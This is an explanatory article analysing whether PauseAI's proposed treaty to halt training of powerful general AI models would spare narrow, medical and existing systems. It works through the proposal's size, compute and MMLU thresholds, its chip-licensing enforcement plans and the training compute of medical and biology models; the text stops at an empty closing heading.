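# PauseAI's claim that a pause on frontier AI would spare narrow, medical and existing AI

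## PauseAI and what it says a pause would spare

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to sign a treaty halting the training of more powerful general AI models. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its members fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. They want the halt to last until developers know how to build such systems safely and the systems are under democratic control. PauseAI says the halt would not apply to narrow systems, and its standard example is software that looks for cancer in medical images. It also says nearly all existing AI would stay legal.

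That assurance has mattered more since September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow progress on frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. It is therefore now a practical question what patients and other users would lose if progress slowed.

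### The organisation and its American namesake

According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put his job on hold to start the group, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its members later protested at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in thirteen countries in May 2024, and outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. PauseAI has had a legal body, the Dutch foundation Stichting PauseAI, since 13 February 2024. Much of its activity happens in national chapters. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* that the French chapter had called a march through Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty.

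Meindertsma now chairs the board. The chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who joined in November 2023 and ran the French chapter. PauseAI announced his promotion around December 2025 in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Holly Elmore founded it and was its executive director in April 2026, when *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) profiled the movement. The two groups share a central demand, and in *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, Elmore describes campaigning for an international treaty to pause frontier development until there is representative oversight and the work can continue safely. Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters that the group "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A supporter posted the news on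 the forum LessWrong as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. In the passages of the email that readers quoted there, PauseAI rejects public attacks on people's character but expresses no disagreement over which AI systems a pause should cover. Since the break, it would still be a mistake to treat Elmore's remarks as PauseAI's policy, or PauseAI's statements as hers, without checking.

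### Training, size and generality

The AI models in dispute are very large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and people can use the model for years without training it again. PauseAI can therefore demand a halt to training while promising that existing models would keep running.

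Each addition or multiplication along the way counts as one FLOP (a floating-point operation), and the total for the whole run is the model's training compute. For language models, engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A model half that size would need just as much compute if it trained on twice as much text, so a rule based on size can leave out models that a rule based on compute would cover, and vice versa.

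A general model can do many unrelated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model released in March 2023, writes computer code, translates, and answers medical questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* describes narrow systems as those that approach or surpass human intelligence in "a small set of capabilities", such as image recognition. A tumour classifier, for example, estimates the probability of cancer from a scan but can't draft a letter to the patient. Neither definition mentions size, and in principle an engineer could build a very large narrow model or a small general one.

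### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause with exemptions predates PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). In the FAQs, the institute said it was asking only the very few companies able to train anything larger than GPT-4 to pause, not calling for a stop to all AI research and development or to the use of systems already on the market. It said most researchers accept training compute as a good proxy for a system's power, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold.

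People who wanted a pause soon broadly agreed on sparing smaller systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate about a pause later in 2023, records rough agreement that governments would ban frontier models, for instance those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models would be unrestricted or regulated by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration.

The institute also cited 2022 research showing that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could generate new biochemical weapons instead. Narrow medical AI therefore can't be assumed harmless, and a rule that exempts narrow systems would presumably allow such a model. PauseAI's exemption is easier to defend as a judgement about one danger, loss of control over very capable general systems, than as a finding that narrow systems are safe.

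The largest difference between the letter and PauseAI's demand is time. The institute wanted six months in which the companies could coordinate, and conceded that its governance reforms would take longer. PauseAI sets conditions for ending the pause but no end date. In September 2025 it dropped the word "temporary" from its public statement because some readers took it as a prediction that researchers would solve the safety problem fairly soon. It said its position had not changed. PauseAI (2024) had been blunter in its proposal of 9 October, which said that the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend may have no solution, and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems".

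The exemption matters more the longer a pause lasts. Over six months, a hospital would hardly notice which AI projects had stopped. Over twenty years, all further improvement in AI would have to come from the systems still permitted, so the promise to spare narrow AI would be most of what PauseAI could offer people who hope AI will advance medicine. How much progress those systems would allow is disputed.

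### Not targeted, and legal

PauseAI makes its promise about narrow AI in its October 2024 proposal. The proposal's main rule would allow developers to train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety. In a note beneath the rule, PauseAI says the rule "does not target narrow AI systems" and gives cancer diagnosis by image recognition as an example, but does not define "narrow".

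Medicine appears in the promise only through that example, and the proposal has no exemption for medical AI as such. A cancer classifier is safe from the ban because it does one thing, whether or not that thing is medical. A chatbot that doctors consult about diagnoses runs on a general model, so the note does not exempt it. PauseAI wrote nothing in the proposal as loose as "medical AI would be spared," though a reader could easily come away with that impression.

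The promise about existing systems comes from a different source, PauseAI's *FAQ*. There the group says it wants to ban only the development of the largest general-purpose systems, not all AI. "Almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal", it says, and so would most future models. The group's reason, given in the next answer, is that it does not regard current models as a threat to human existence and thinks most of the next ones probably won't be either.

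"Almost all" most naturally refers to the number of models. There are a great many small classifiers, recommendation engines and speech recognisers, and only a handful of frontier models, so the sentence could be true by a wide margin even if the few exceptions were the models that the most people use. PauseAI does not name the exceptions.

Neither promise means that the spared systems would go on as before. They could remain legal but need a licence, or be harmed by a policy aimed at other systems. The October 2024 proposal has several measures that could affect them in these ways. A new international agency would have to approve deployments, as well as new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. PauseAI attached its note about narrow AI to the ban on powerful general systems, but not to the approval requirement. Taken literally, the proposal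 would exempt a hospital group training a large image model from the ban but still require it to apply to the agency.

Some of the proposal's additional measures would apply more broadly. PauseAI wanted to ban training on copyrighted material, which could include the journals and textbooks a medical developer might want to use. It also wanted to make the creators of models liable for crimes that others commit with them. For the longer term, it suggested that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and restricting advances in computer chips. Both restrictions could affect medical AI, because developers of tumour classifiers use the same kinds of chips and many of the same methods as developers of chatbots.

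PauseAI lists the copyright and liability rules as other ways to slow development, and raises the limits on chips and publications as policies to consider for a time when anyone could train a dangerous model cheaply. A government could adopt the core treaty without any of these, so it would be unfair to treat them as a hidden ban. But the core treaty is the only part of the package from which PauseAI expressly excludes narrow AI.

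### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to "more powerful"

PauseAI has changed the wording of its proposed ban but not its promise about existing AI. In an older version of its *FAQ*, the group called for a ban on "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". In the version online on 30 April 2026, this had become "more powerful general AI systems". In both versions, the conditions for lifting the ban are provably safe AI and democratic control.

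The older text is undated, but PauseAI probably wrote it between September 2023 and early October 2024. In it, PauseAI refers to Chinese restrictions that lasted until September 2023, so it wrote the text after that. The text also survives in test build 95 of the group's website, which had reached build 158 by 5 October 2024. It is less clear when the FAQ changed. PauseAI still used GPT-4 as its yardstick in the proposal of 9 October 2024, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the FAQ changed after that date.

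The new wording differs from the old in two ways. First, it adds the word "general", so the demand itself now excludes narrow AI. The older sentence, taken by itself, covered any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, and readers had to infer from the surrounding sentences that PauseAI meant general-purpose systems.

The other change, removing GPT-4 as a fixed threshold, matters more for existing AI. When Meindertsma founded the group, GPT-4 was two months old, and a ban on anything stronger would have affected hardly any product on sale. Companies then released stronger models, and by September 2025 PauseAI's own newsletter was reporting on GPT-5. Read literally, the older sentence would have made a growing number of models in daily use illegal, which fit poorly with the preceding sentence's assurance that almost all existing AI would be legal. Removing GPT-4 resolves the conflict only if "more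 powerful" means more powerful than whatever exists when the halt begins. That is the natural reading, though PauseAI does not state it.

On that reading, the ban is more lenient toward existing products but harder to define. Each year without a treaty would permit more models, including some that the older wording would have forbidden, and two governments that signed in different years could be agreeing to different limits. An inspector would also need a way to measure power to decide whether a new model was more powerful than the old ones. PauseAI's proposal, which the group revised again in February 2025, offers number of parameters, amount of training compute and capability as measures.

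## How the proposal separates banned models from permitted ones

### Three tests, any one of which is enough

In the version of its proposal dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI defines a general model as one that meets any of three tests:

- more than 10^12 parameters (a trillion);
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute;
- expected capabilities above a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

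A developer could train such a model only if someone could guarantee its safety. PauseAI does not specify who would give this guarantee or what would count as one. The February text is still available on a mirror of PauseAI's website. The numbers may have changed in a later version, dated April 2026. In that version, PauseAI also gives a large enough coalition of countries a veto over deploying even a safe superhuman system.

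The first two tests overlap a good deal. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the compute limit after about 1.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

Developers routinely train large language models on so much text that a model big enough to break the size limit would nearly always break the compute limit too. A model with 100 billion parameters is well inside the size limit, but would break the compute limit if trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The size limit therefore matters mainly for very large models trained on little data.

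PauseAI added the third test to catch small models. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that better data and training methods can make a small model dangerous. In October 2024 the ceiling was GPT-4. PauseAI later replaced it with an MMLU score almost identical to the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. This barely moved the ceiling but gave inspectors a number to check. They would have to check it before training, when PauseAI admits a model's capabilities are hard to predict. If a developer expected a score of 80% but the trained model scored 88%, the banned model would already exist.

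A tumour classifier can't process text, so it has no MMLU score. For models that work only with images or molecules, just the size and compute tests apply.

The February revision also changed how the rule uses the word "general". In October, PauseAI restricted "general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" and used the three tests to define "more powerful than GPT-4". "General" was a separate, undefined condition, so the developer of an enormous protein model could have argued that the model wasn't general and the ban didn't apply. In February, PauseAI used the tests to define "general" instead, which makes that argument much weaker.

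### Approvals, copyright and chips

Most of PauseAI's other measures cover "AI models" or "AI systems" of any kind. PauseAI suggests requiring the international agency's approval to train models with more than a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins. It gives no criteria for approval and no time limit for a decision. It also doesn't say whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised data, counts as a new training run. If it does, a hospital adapting a seven-billion-parameter language model to its own records would have to apply for approval, perhaps every time it updated the model.

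The agency would also approve deployments, and PauseAI sets no minimum model size for this requirement. Testers would look for dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harm), and developers could release only models without them. Read literally, the rule covers even the smallest tumour classifier, including one that a medical regulator has already cleared. The agency would probably approve such a classifier quickly, since it is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities. Drug-design models are a harder case because testers would look for the ability to generate biochemical weapons, which researchers found in one such model in 2022. For this branch of narrow medical AI, the deployment check could be a bigger obstacle than the training ban.

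PauseAI hopes that its proposed ban on training with copyrighted material would slow both progress towards superintelligence and the growth of inequality, and help with copyright disputes. The ban might not affect a hospital that trains a classifier on its own scans. PauseAI does not say whether a developer who relies on published material could comply by getting a licence from the copyright owner.

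PauseAI's possible later limits on chips and publications are meant to prepare for a time when someone could build a superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Its example of an advance in algorithms is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models. Developers of medical image models have also adopted the Transformer, and would have gone without it if governments had kept it secret.

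PauseAI's page about the risks of a pause goes further than the proposal and supports pausing "relevant" improvements in chips and algorithms. This is a response to the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who objects that developers could exploit years of chip progress all at once when a pause ended. If the price-performance of AI chips keeps doubling every two and a half years, chips will be 16 times better value after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Stopping chip progress would prevent that sudden jump, but it would also deny the same gains to developers of tumour classifiers.

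### Why PauseAI left "narrow" undefined

If a treaty exempted narrow AI by name, companies would have good reason to call their models narrow. In an earlier draft of the same page, PauseAI warned of "strong incentives to stretch the definition" and said this was why it used the three tests instead. The worry is realistic. A model that only writes computer code is narrow by most definitions, yet PauseAI lists writing code among the dangerous capabilities it wants to restrict, along with manipulating people and planning strategically.

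In the later version, PauseAI dropped the warning about incentives. It says instead that virtually all narrow models escape the restrictions because they "tend to be relatively small", but that a sufficiently powerful one might develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. For example, a very good image generator might produce pictures of working code, and a very good video model might make a film in which an AI plans a successful takeover. PauseAI's best example is an existing one, language models, which developers train only to predict the next word but which have to learn a great deal about the world to do it well. PauseAI says it therefore leaves "narrow" and "general" undefined and relies on the tests.

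This is a reasonable way to write a safety rule, but it weakens the promise to spare narrow AI. If powerful narrow models can be dangerous, PauseAI has a reason not to exempt them, and the February definition counts a narrow model as general once it crosses a threshold. The note about cancer diagnosis describes the group's aim, but it doesn't give the developer of a very large cancer model a right to train it. The promise therefore relies on a prediction that narrow models will stay small.

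The forecast seems likely to hold for ordinary image classifiers. It is less reliable over a pause that might last decades, because the pause would change what companies build. If general models were banned, companies could move much of the money, engineering talent and computing power now devoted to them to narrow models, and some of those would get larger.

A narrow model caught by the tests could still be allowed if its developer could guarantee its safety. Safety might be much easier to guarantee for a system that only labels scans than for one that writes and runs code. This may be the best defence of a rule without an exemption for narrow models, though PauseAI doesn't make this argument.

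Other campaigners have written an exemption into the treaty itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under *Article IV*, the treaty's executive council could vote by a two-thirds majority to create carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the agency's head considers safe. Developers with a carve-out could train models with more than 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they could expect approval by default. Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody would need permission.

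MIRI's general limits are much stricter than PauseAI's, but its draft is in one respect more lenient for small models. Training a model with slightly more than a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer could start work under MIRI's draft but would have to apply first under PauseAI's proposal. The two groups' positions may not be far apart in practice, since PauseAI's German chapter, in *Zum KI-Gipfel-Appell*, names a MIRI draft as one possible solution.

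Critics also say the line catches too little. Daniel Tan, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that PauseAI designed its policy when progress came mostly from larger training runs, whereas developers increasingly improve results by giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. A limit on training would miss that gain. PauseAI partly answers this objection because its third test is based on capability and it also supports a pause on improvements in how models run, though it concedes that software is harder to control than hardware. Tan's objection is still a problem for PauseAI's promise that almost all existing models would stay legal, because governments would have to restrict how people use those models to close the gap.

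PauseAI would not decide alone which models are banned. It expects a political compromise and describes the likely effect of its lobbying as "vaguely directional". It also takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that public fear could one day make all AI development taboo or illegal. It responds by stating clearly when development should resume and asking for a ban on only the largest general models. Governments might keep to that proposal, but they could also lower the thresholds or add the exemption that PauseAI left out.

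### Elmore on exemptions

Holly Elmore, representing PauseAI, described a looser boundary in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (29 February 2024). The host summed up the pause as covering frontier models that cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but not safety research or, he guessed, general work on hardware and software. Elmore replied that this was only the example the group generally gave. PauseAI wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from advancing and was open to any policy that would achieve this, possibly including restrictions on hardware or algorithms.

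According to the Future of Life Institute transcript, Elmore then said, "I wouldn't say we're committed to exempting other areas". She added that narrow AI was not the target if it posed no extinction risk and no risk of "unmitigated societal upheaval". By "other areas" she most likely meant hardware and algorithms, which she had just been discussing, though out of context the remark could be read as an admission that PauseAI might target tumour classifiers. The remark still matters for medicine, because medical developers depend on both hardware and algorithms.

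Elmore's description of narrow AI has a second condition that PauseAI's written proposal lacks. She did not promise to spare a narrow system that could cause social upheaval, for instance by putting many people out of work, even if it threatened no one's life. Her position on training data was more cautious than the later proposal's. She said she would not promote a law that made data too expensive to use, because it would obscure the real reason for a pause, which is danger. These remarks are evidence of how PauseAI's representatives explained the policy in early 2024. Elmore now leads an organisation that PauseAI has disowned.

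### Enforcing a compute limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) contains the most detailed plan for enforcing such a line. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, is one of its eight authors. The proposed system, called a Compute Pause Button, uses only one of PauseAI's three measures, training compute. The paper argues that capability should not be the main trigger because tests of dangerous capabilities can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, an argument that is in tension with PauseAI's third test.

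Capability tests would have a supporting role. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit soon becomes too high. Whenever a developer matched an earlier result with less compute, an expert panel could lower the limit. This is one of the plan's most important details for narrow AI, because if the same limit applied to everyone, faster progress in language models would also reduce the compute allowed for protein or tumour models, even if their own methods had not improved.

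Enforcement would begin with manufacturers, who would give every high-performance chip a unique identifier. A central registry would record each chip's owner, location and declared purpose. Software built into the chip would count its operations. After a set number, the chip would shut down or slow severely until a licensing authority renewed its allowance, which it could do even if the chip had no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could introduce a basic version within about a year by updating existing chips, though a well-funded developer might tamper with it. A more secure version, which needs years of research, would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that issued receipts for the work done. Adding up the receipts would give the total compute used to produce a finished model.

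A developer could try to evade the limit by splitting one large training run into many small ones. Inspectors would have to compare records from different sites to catch this. Cloud companies would check the identity and plans of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, auditors would examine usage logs, and some sites could face surprise inspections. Governments would also license chip exports and cap production, partly on the model of the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs.

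Hardly any hospital could exceed the 10^25 FLOP limit by itself. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. A hospital with 1,000 of them would have to run them continuously for more than nine months to reach the limit, and one with 16 would need about fifty years.

The administrative burden would reach much smaller users. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* proposes that governments list every company and data centre that has AI chips, and have them install the licensing software. It mentions no minimum number of chips. A hospital or laboratory with its own cluster would have to register the chips, declare what they are for, renew their licences and perhaps open its logs to auditors. If it rented computing power instead, the cloud company would handle much of this, but the hospital or laboratory would have to prove its identity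 and describe its project.

Licence renewals could be automatic in normal circumstances, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, so the routine burden might be small. A bigger problem is that the chips count operations whether they are training a model or running one. A hospital that read scans on licensed chips would use up its allowance with each patient, and a late renewal could slow or stop a clinical service. The plan's licensing scheme has no separate arrangement for medical users. A regulator could solve this fairly easily by giving hospitals a large allowance or a long grace period. The sealed processors might also be able to verify what type of model a chip is training, which would make a real exemption for narrow AI easier to police.

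### The surveillance objection

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November 2026 that banning AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He was responding to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, not to PauseAI. Hendrycks wanted developers to stop their largest training runs indefinitely, but he would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. His proposal is similar enough to PauseAI's that the objection applies to both.

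How much surveillance a pause needs depends on where governments set the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite one figure from existing regulatory proposals, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Few organisations own a cluster that large, and inspectors could monitor them all without involving anyone else. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s. MIRI chose that level to exclude most household and personal use. This threshold is roughly 6,000 times lower and would cover many universities and research hospitals.

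Hodak's phrase is an exaggeration at PauseAI's present limit of 10^25 FLOP, because the plan would track chips and large customers rather than the population. A registry of millions of chips a year would still be a very large undertaking, however. His objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. If training a dangerous model one day costs a few thousand dollars, as PauseAI expects, inspectors will have to look for it on ordinary computers. PauseAI has already suggested that governments could suppress dangerous algorithms with the methods they now use against illegal pornography. If training became that cheap, inspectors would have to treat a hospital's small cluster with as much suspicion as any other, whatever the hospital was using it for.

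## Where medical and existing AI systems fall under those rules

Most medical AI in use is far below PauseAI's limits. The best public guide to it is the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. About three-quarters were for radiology, including software that flags a possible stroke on a brain scan or marks a suspicious area on a mammogram. The list leaves out drug-design software and most of the chatbots that doctors consult, because the agency generally doesn't regulate them as devices. It is therefore a good guide to the products PauseAI has in mind, but not to all medical AI.

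### The sizes of medical models

Manufacturers seldom publish the size of the models in their products, but ResNet-50, an image network that many researchers have adapted to medical images, is a fair stand-in for an ordinary scan classifier. It has about 26 million parameters, and training it on the standard collection of 1.3 million photographs takes roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP, about three million times less than PauseAI's compute limit.

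Pathology models, which analyze microscope slides, are much larger. Microsoft and the American hospital network Providence trained Prov-GigaPath, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, on 1.3 billion small tiles cut from slides. If each tile counts as about 200 tokens, one pass through the tiles takes roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The real figure is higher because the model trains on several versions of each tile, but even ten times as much would be hundreds of times below the limit.

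With round numbers, a model of this size that trained on a trillion tokens would need:

6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

The limit is about 1,700 times higher. Sixteen H100 chips could finish the job in about eleven days. At 200 tokens per image, the developer would need five billion images, far more than any hospital owns.

Medical language models need far more compute, and nearly all of it is used before medical training begins. Google made MedGemma 27B by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a general model with 27 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. That general training took about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

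The table compares these systems with AlphaFold 2, with the largest well-documented protein and DNA models, and with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and adapt. Several compute figures are estimates from the rule of thumb.

| System | Use | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^12 parameters? | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Over 86% on MMLU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
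| ResNet-50 | image classification | 26 million | 3 × 10^18 | no | no | no score |
| Prov-GigaPath | pathology slides | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^21 per pass | no | no | no score |
| AlphaFold 2 | protein shapes | 93 million | 3 × 10^21 | no | no | no score |
| xTrimoPGLM | proteins | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | no | no | no score |
| ESM3 | protein design | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | no | no | no score |
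| EDEN | DNA, gene therapy | 28 billion | 2.0 × 10^24 | no | no | no score |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | no | no | no score |
| MedGemma 27B | medical text and images | 27 billion | 2.3 × 10^24 | no | no | no (base model about 79%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 117 billion | 3 × 10^24 | no | no | yes (90%) |

None of the medical or biological models in the table would break the training ban, so PauseAI's promise holds for today's narrow systems, even though its tests don't exempt them. But every system in the table except ResNet-50 and AlphaFold 2 has more than a billion parameters, so under the separate approval rule, its developer would have to apply to the international agency before training a successor of the same size.

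### How close the largest biology models come

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA that learns to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 22% of PauseAI's limit. The rule comes from research on text models, but biologists also apply it to DNA models, as *C3P* (2026) does to compare the training compute of several.

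EDEN is almost as large. Basecamp Research, which built it to design gene and cell therapies, reported in January 2026 that training took 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP and called the model comparable in scale to GPT-4-class models. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much, so the comparison overstates EDEN's scale. The model size and token count in *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* give a slightly lower figure for EDEN, 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

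These are exceptions. The research group Epoch AI has a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, and most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biology training runs are about a hundred times smaller than frontier runs. PauseAI's limit is also well below the frontier, though, so the largest biology models are only about five times below that limit.

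How long that margin will last depends on how fast training compute grows. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute behind the largest protein and DNA language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 6.0. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2, which appeared in February 2025, would reach the limit in about fourteen months, so some biology model should have crossed it around spring 2026. At twofold growth, it would take a little over two years. EDEN, announced almost a year after Evo 2, used slightly less compute, which suggests that compute for the very largest models has grown more slowly than the trend.

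Compute grew faster in the past. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* calculated average growth of eight- to tenfold a year over the preceding six years. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) found that the rapid growth mostly happened between 2017 and 2021. Specialised models such as AlphaFold are further from the limit. The largest use about a tenth of the compute of the protein language models, and their compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, starting from 10^23 FLOP, they would reach the limit in about six years, but this is only a rough guide because Epoch AI's range for their growth is very wide.

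Developers of biology models may also have little reason to exceed a compute limit. Epoch AI thinks these models are held back more by the availability and quality of data than by compute. If so, the limit would hinder this branch of medicine less than it would hinder chatbot makers.

### Why biology models are the hard case

Evo 2 might not count as narrow AI. It can't hold a conversation, write software or make plans, so it has little to do with PauseAI's main fear of losing control over AI. But it is unusually versatile within biology. It can estimate whether a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, is harmful, and it can generate whole bacterial genomes. Brixi and colleagues say they emphasised "generalist capabilities", and Epoch AI classifies Evo 2 and ESM3 as general-purpose models. Reasonable inspectors could disagree about whether PauseAI's note on narrow AI applies to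 such a model.

Biology models are also a hard case because they could help someone make a weapon. A model that predicts how mutations change a protein can help a researcher design a vaccine, but it might also help someone make a virus more harmful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI-enabled design can help modify pathogens' traits and how they interact with the immune system. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

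Evo 2's developers tried to reduce this danger by leaving out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. In their tests, the model was poor at predicting the DNA of such viruses, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. This is good evidence that the released model cannot model these viruses well, but weaker evidence about what others could do with it, because the developers published the parameters, code and data. Epoch AI points out that someone with a model's parameters can fine-tune it on the missing sequences and recover the ability.

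Few developers take even this precaution. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 1.4% of the biology models in its database that were not frontier language models.

A compute limit is a poor way to find dangerous biology models. Epoch AI suspects that compute matters even less for misuse than for biological ability in general, and the drug-design model that generated designs for biochemical weapons in 2022 was small. Even so, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. xTrimoPGLM's training used six times the biological threshold. The order was thus stricter on biology models than on others trained with the same compute, whereas PauseAI mentions narrow models mainly to reassure people that a pause would spare them.

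Other controls would better address the danger from biology models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI regulation, discusses assessing the riskiest biological tools individually and allowing only researchers with relevant expertise unlimited access. Governments could also require companies that manufacture DNA to screen orders, since a designed virus is harmless until someone makes it. Under either approach, a cancer researcher could keep using a powerful model. Testers under PauseAI's deployment rule might spot a dangerous biology model, but the rule doesn't provide for access by trusted laboratories.

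### What happens when the compute limit falls

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same ability with about six times less compute each year. Three years of progress at that rate reduces the compute needed 216-fold:

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

If governments lowered the limit to match, as the Compute Pause Button plan proposes, a model the size of Evo 2 would exceed it after ten months, one the size of ESM3 after fifteen months, and one the size of xTrimoPGLM after about nineteen. The billion-parameter example above would stay under the limit for just over four years, and AlphaFold 2 for about four and a half. Even a new ResNet-50 would be illegal to train after eight or nine years.

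That last result is almost certainly too pessimistic. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because developers could no longer test ideas on the largest models and governments might restrict publication. A panel could also stop lowering the limit long before it covered ordinary classifiers. The result for large biology models is harder to dismiss, because it requires only a year or two of progress.

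The new limit would also cover small general models. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of several that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with eight billion parameters, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with only one billion parameters, took 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP and would be just over the limit after three years.

Governments could avoid most of the harm to biology by lowering the limit only for models that process text. PauseAI has not proposed this, perhaps because it thinks a powerful enough image or video model could also become dangerous.

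### The MMLU test and small general models

Inspectors would not have to keep changing the MMLU threshold, because a score of 86% represents the same performance on the same questions however little compute the model needed.

Its effect on medical language models is less benign. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, which passes both of the other tests, scored 90%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a good personal computer, scored 85.3%, just below the ceiling. Models like these appeal to hospitals because they can run them on site without sending patient records to an outside company. Under PauseAI's rule, a developer could not train a better one from scratch without guaranteeing its safety.

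Fine-tuning a permitted model for medicine could push its score over the ceiling and get it banned. At least six of MMLU's 57 subjects are medical or closely related, including anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. If a developer raised a model's score by ten points in each of those six and left the rest unchanged, its overall score would rise by about one point, from 85.3% to 86.4%, assuming all subjects count equally. In practice, fine-tuning often makes a model slightly worse at other subjects, which might keep it below the ceiling, but a rule meant to stop superintelligence should not depend on that.

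The size limit can cover general models trained with relatively little compute. Many developers now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. UberWeb counts only these active parameters when it estimates compute. Kimi K2, released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has just over a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well within the compute limit. PauseAI does not say whether inspectors should count all the parameters or only the active ones. If they count all of them, a model like Kimi K2 is over the size limit.

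### Models that people already use

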